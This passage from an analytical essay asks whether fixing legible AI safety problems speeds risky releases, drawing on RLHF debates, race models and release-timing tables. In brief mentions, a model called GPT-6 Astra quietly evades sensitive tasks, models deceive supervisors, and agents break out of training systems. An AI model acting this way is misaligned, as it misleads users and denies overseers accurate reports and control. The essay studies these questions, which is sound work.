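Even then, the time saved may be lost elsewhere. The company may tighten its standard or have to wait for chips. It may also use the improvement for a more capable model. This is a form of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when protection improves. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous models.

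Suppose a company won't release a model until its classifier blocks 99% of attacks, a standard it will reach on 30 November with its current method. The model and the product were ready in September, and the chips to serve the model arrive on 20 October. Outside researchers then publish a method that would let the company reach the standard 60 days sooner. These numbers are invented.

| What happens | Safety work ends | Release | Days gained |
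|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its old method | 30 November | 30 November | 0 |
| It adopts the new method | 1 October | 20 October, when the chips arrive | 41 |
| It also raises the standard to 99.5%, which takes 30 more days | 31 October | 31 October | 30 |
| It also trains the model further and adapts the classifier, which takes another 20 days | 20 November | 20 November | 10 |

The researchers saved 60 days of work, but customers get the model only 10 days sooner. Customers also get a more capable model, which might worry Dai more than the earlier release. If the company had promised to launch at a conference on 30 November, the method would not have brought the release forward.

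Whether an earlier release is worth accepting depends mostly on what the company would have done without the fix. Let *q* be the chance that it would have released the model anyway, and *p* the chance that the unsolved problem would then have caused a catastrophe. If the company would have waited, the fix brings the release forward by *D* days. Each day lost raises the risk from illegible problems by *b*, because researchers have less time to work on them. The fix then lowers the total risk by about

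$$q\,p - (1-q)\,b\,D$$

Suppose *q* is 20%, *p* is 2% and *b* is 0.01 percentage points. The benefit of the fix is then 0.4 percentage points. The harm from an earlier release is 0.08 points if the release comes forward by 10 days, 0.33 points for 41 days, and 0.48 points for 60. The fix is therefore worth making unless it brings the release forward by nearly all of the 60 days.

Dai's first step amounts to assuming that *q* is close to zero, so that solving the problem has only the harm and none of the benefit. Commenters who expect leaders to deploy anyway think *q* is close to one, which would leave only the benefit. Nobody has measured *b*, and it may be close to zero for most releases, because it counts only the time lost before a model powerful enough for illegible problems to cause a catastrophe.

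### Did human feedback speed up chatbots?

Safety researchers had a similar argument years earlier about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests and also made it a better assistant. Critics said the method had made AI more profitable and so sped up the industry. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, answered them in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

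Christiano had wanted to work on the harder problem of how people can supervise an AI whose work they can't easily judge. He expected simple human feedback to fail there. But he thought few people would work on fixing its flaws until someone had built a working version and seen those flaws, and several of the more ambitious proposals needed the same components.

He thought the method had done little to speed up AI, because companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good examples, and other researchers would have developed human feedback anyway. He also thought that avoiding it would slow progress only for a while, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then invest more suddenly when they found out. In a footnote he later guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

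Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He argued that human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. He thought they would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before.

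In their exchange in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano accepted this as plausible. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go to companies aiming directly at human-level AI.

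Those figures cover the whole ChatGPT release. Habryka credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have done about as well, so his figure for human feedback alone would be close to zero.

The available evidence on this was poor. OpenAI had released two similar GPT-3.5 models, the earlier one without this kind of reinforcement learning and the later one with it. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences, though other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the training data as well. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he called economically unviable, but he was relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback.

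If the guess is right, Microsoft launched Bing without the training, which made the product worse but didn't delay it. The dispute is therefore mainly about a different route from the one Dai describes. A safety method can make a product more attractive, which brings in money and competitors, even if no executive delayed a launch to wait for it.

In a footnote, Dai summarises Christiano's defence as the claim that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem before they can tackle a less legible one that depends on it. Dai would dispute the details of that dependency, and would also ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

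### Wentworth's worry about hidden problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, agreed with much of Dai's post *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* but had a different concern. He commented that people who make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones "actively worse". His main example was human feedback. People reward answers that look good to them, so training can remove the visible signs of a fault and leave the fault itself.

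He was also suspicious of the form of Dai's argument, that people should avoid a good change because others will respond to it badly. Dai answered that the usual argument against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI is dangerous only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the cases differed, because capabilities researchers are building the dangerous thing themselves.

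Christiano had already replied to the claim that human feedback hides problems. He argued that researchers can still study models trained without it. They can also deliberately use weak supervisors, then have stronger ones check what the weak ones missed. He doubted that visible faults would push companies towards deeper repairs, because most such faults have other quick fixes.

GPT-6 Astra gives Wentworth's worry some support, because OpenAI suspected that its safety training had accidentally taught the model to quietly evade sensitive tasks. But customers soon noticed the fault.

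If Wentworth is right, solving a safety problem can be harmful even when it has no effect on the release date. Managers who had set the date months earlier would still launch the model on schedule, but its remaining faults would be harder to see.

### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

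A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team settles on

$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\mu}{e\,n}\right)$$

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and neither gains by changing its level alone. The race then ends in disaster half the time. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises to two-thirds, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

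The model has no variable for better safety methods, but we can represent them by reducing how much each unit of safety lowers a team's score. Halving that amount has the same effect as doubling *µ*. In the two-team example, this cuts the risk from 50% to zero when the teams know nothing about capabilities, and from 67% to 42% when they know everything. Better safety methods never raise the risk here. But the teams can't choose to wait, so the model leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement leads a team to release sooner.

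*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two rival states that are developing a dangerous technology and can wait before deploying it. In each period, they may learn more about the technology. Instead of waiting, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it knows enough, a weaker and safer one. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race would. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

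Making the most powerful version safer has two effects in this model. It lowers the chance of disaster each time a state deploys that version, but it can also persuade a state to deploy it instead of waiting or choosing the weaker one. In one numerical example, the states' enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead:

| Chance of disaster from the most powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
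| Above about 20% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if they draw level |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys a weaker version, and both deploy the most powerful one if they draw level |
| Below about 17% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have |

An improvement from 21% to 19% therefore makes the race more dangerous overall. Further improvements reliably lower the total risk only once the technology is safe enough that both states always deploy their most powerful version. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* states more generally that when competitors are holding back the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making them safer.

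This is close to Dai's argument and depends on a similar condition. Safety work can backfire when fear of a disaster is keeping the rivals from deploying. If they are such bitter enemies that they would deploy anyway, making the technology safer reduces the danger. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, safety work can backfire even without competition, though competition often makes the effect stronger.

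Neither model shows what an AI company would do. Stafford and his co-authors had in mind military competition between states, where one success can end the race. AI companies release a new model every few months and also have to think about customers, courts and investors. Stafford's model also fixes the speed of research and assumes that the rivals reach the least dangerous stable outcome. Most importantly for Dai's argument, it assumes that both states know the chance of disaster. It therefore leaves out the danger that worries Dai most, which is illegible problems that the people in charge don't know about.

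The results also depend on the assumptions. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. When enmity is greatest, they are also safer if each team knows only its own capability than if all teams know everyone's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that sharing information about capabilities is usually less risky than keeping it private, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. A shorter account of that research, *Information in risky technology races*, warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own.

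### Release dates and the pace of progress

Dai worries about when someone will deploy very powerful AI. The holds at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly delayed the sale of particular models, which may have had little effect on that timing. A company can use a model for its own research while customers wait, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

A company that holds back a model can also use the chips that would have served customers to develop the next one. Suppose serving the new model would take 20% of the company's chips. A 60-day hold then frees as much computing power as the whole company uses in 12 days. But the company loses user feedback and revenue that could have bought more chips. Ending a hold early could therefore speed up the company's research if these losses outweigh the benefit of the freed chips, or slow it down for a while if they don't.

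Different safety fixes therefore affect different dates:

| Fix | What it can bring forward |
|---|---|
| A better misuse classifier | The sale of a finished model |
| Better monitoring of agents inside the company | Staff use of a new model, and the research they do with it |
| Training systems that agents can't break out of | The training of later models |
| Stronger protection for model weights | The start of a large training run |

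OpenAI patched its systems and cut its models off from the internet, then restarted training on 1 October 2026, almost seven weeks before it had a new Astra to sell. Someone who wants more time for illegible problems should probably worry more about fixes like these than about better classifiers. But the case for these fixes is also stronger, because insecure training systems are dangerous even if the company never releases the model. One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that an AI could cause a catastrophe during training or testing.

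A richer or more capable company may also choose to be more careful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that if each gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the last, the developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more capable. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because rivals soon pick up the same advances and the developer loses its lead.

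### Safety benefits of an earlier release

An earlier release can also help safety researchers. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen once people have systems much closer to being dangerous, because those systems can show faults such as deceiving their supervisors. A commenter on Dai's post similarly argued that problems become easier to solve as they become more legible, because researchers can reproduce them in experiments and test solutions. Researchers who abandon a problem at that point could be leaving just as the work becomes productive.

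This is a good reason to let researchers study advanced models, but a weaker reason to sell them. A company can give outside evaluators access before launch, as OpenAI did when it let METR test GPT-5 for three weeks. Release adds many more people, who use the model in ways no tester planned.

An earlier release can also change public opinion. Christiano thought it might even have been good for the public to wake up to AI a week sooner. Another commenter on his post suggested that sudden advances such as ChatGPT could make ordinary people more supportive of regulation. Habryka, however, expected a race between Microsoft and Google to make AI harder to regulate.

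If the next model's date stays the same, an earlier release also gives everyone more time to find the current model's faults before a more powerful one arrives. This advantage disappears if the company uses the extra revenue and feedback to bring the next model forward too.

Releasing a model can even make an illegible problem legible. Few people at OpenAI seem to have worried about emotional dependence when the company launched GPT-4o, but lawsuits from the families of people who died have since made the problem hard for any AI company to overlook. If the families are right about the cause, people died before the company understood the danger. Learning from release also requires that someone can still correct the mistake, and Dai is concerned with mistakes that nobody could correct.
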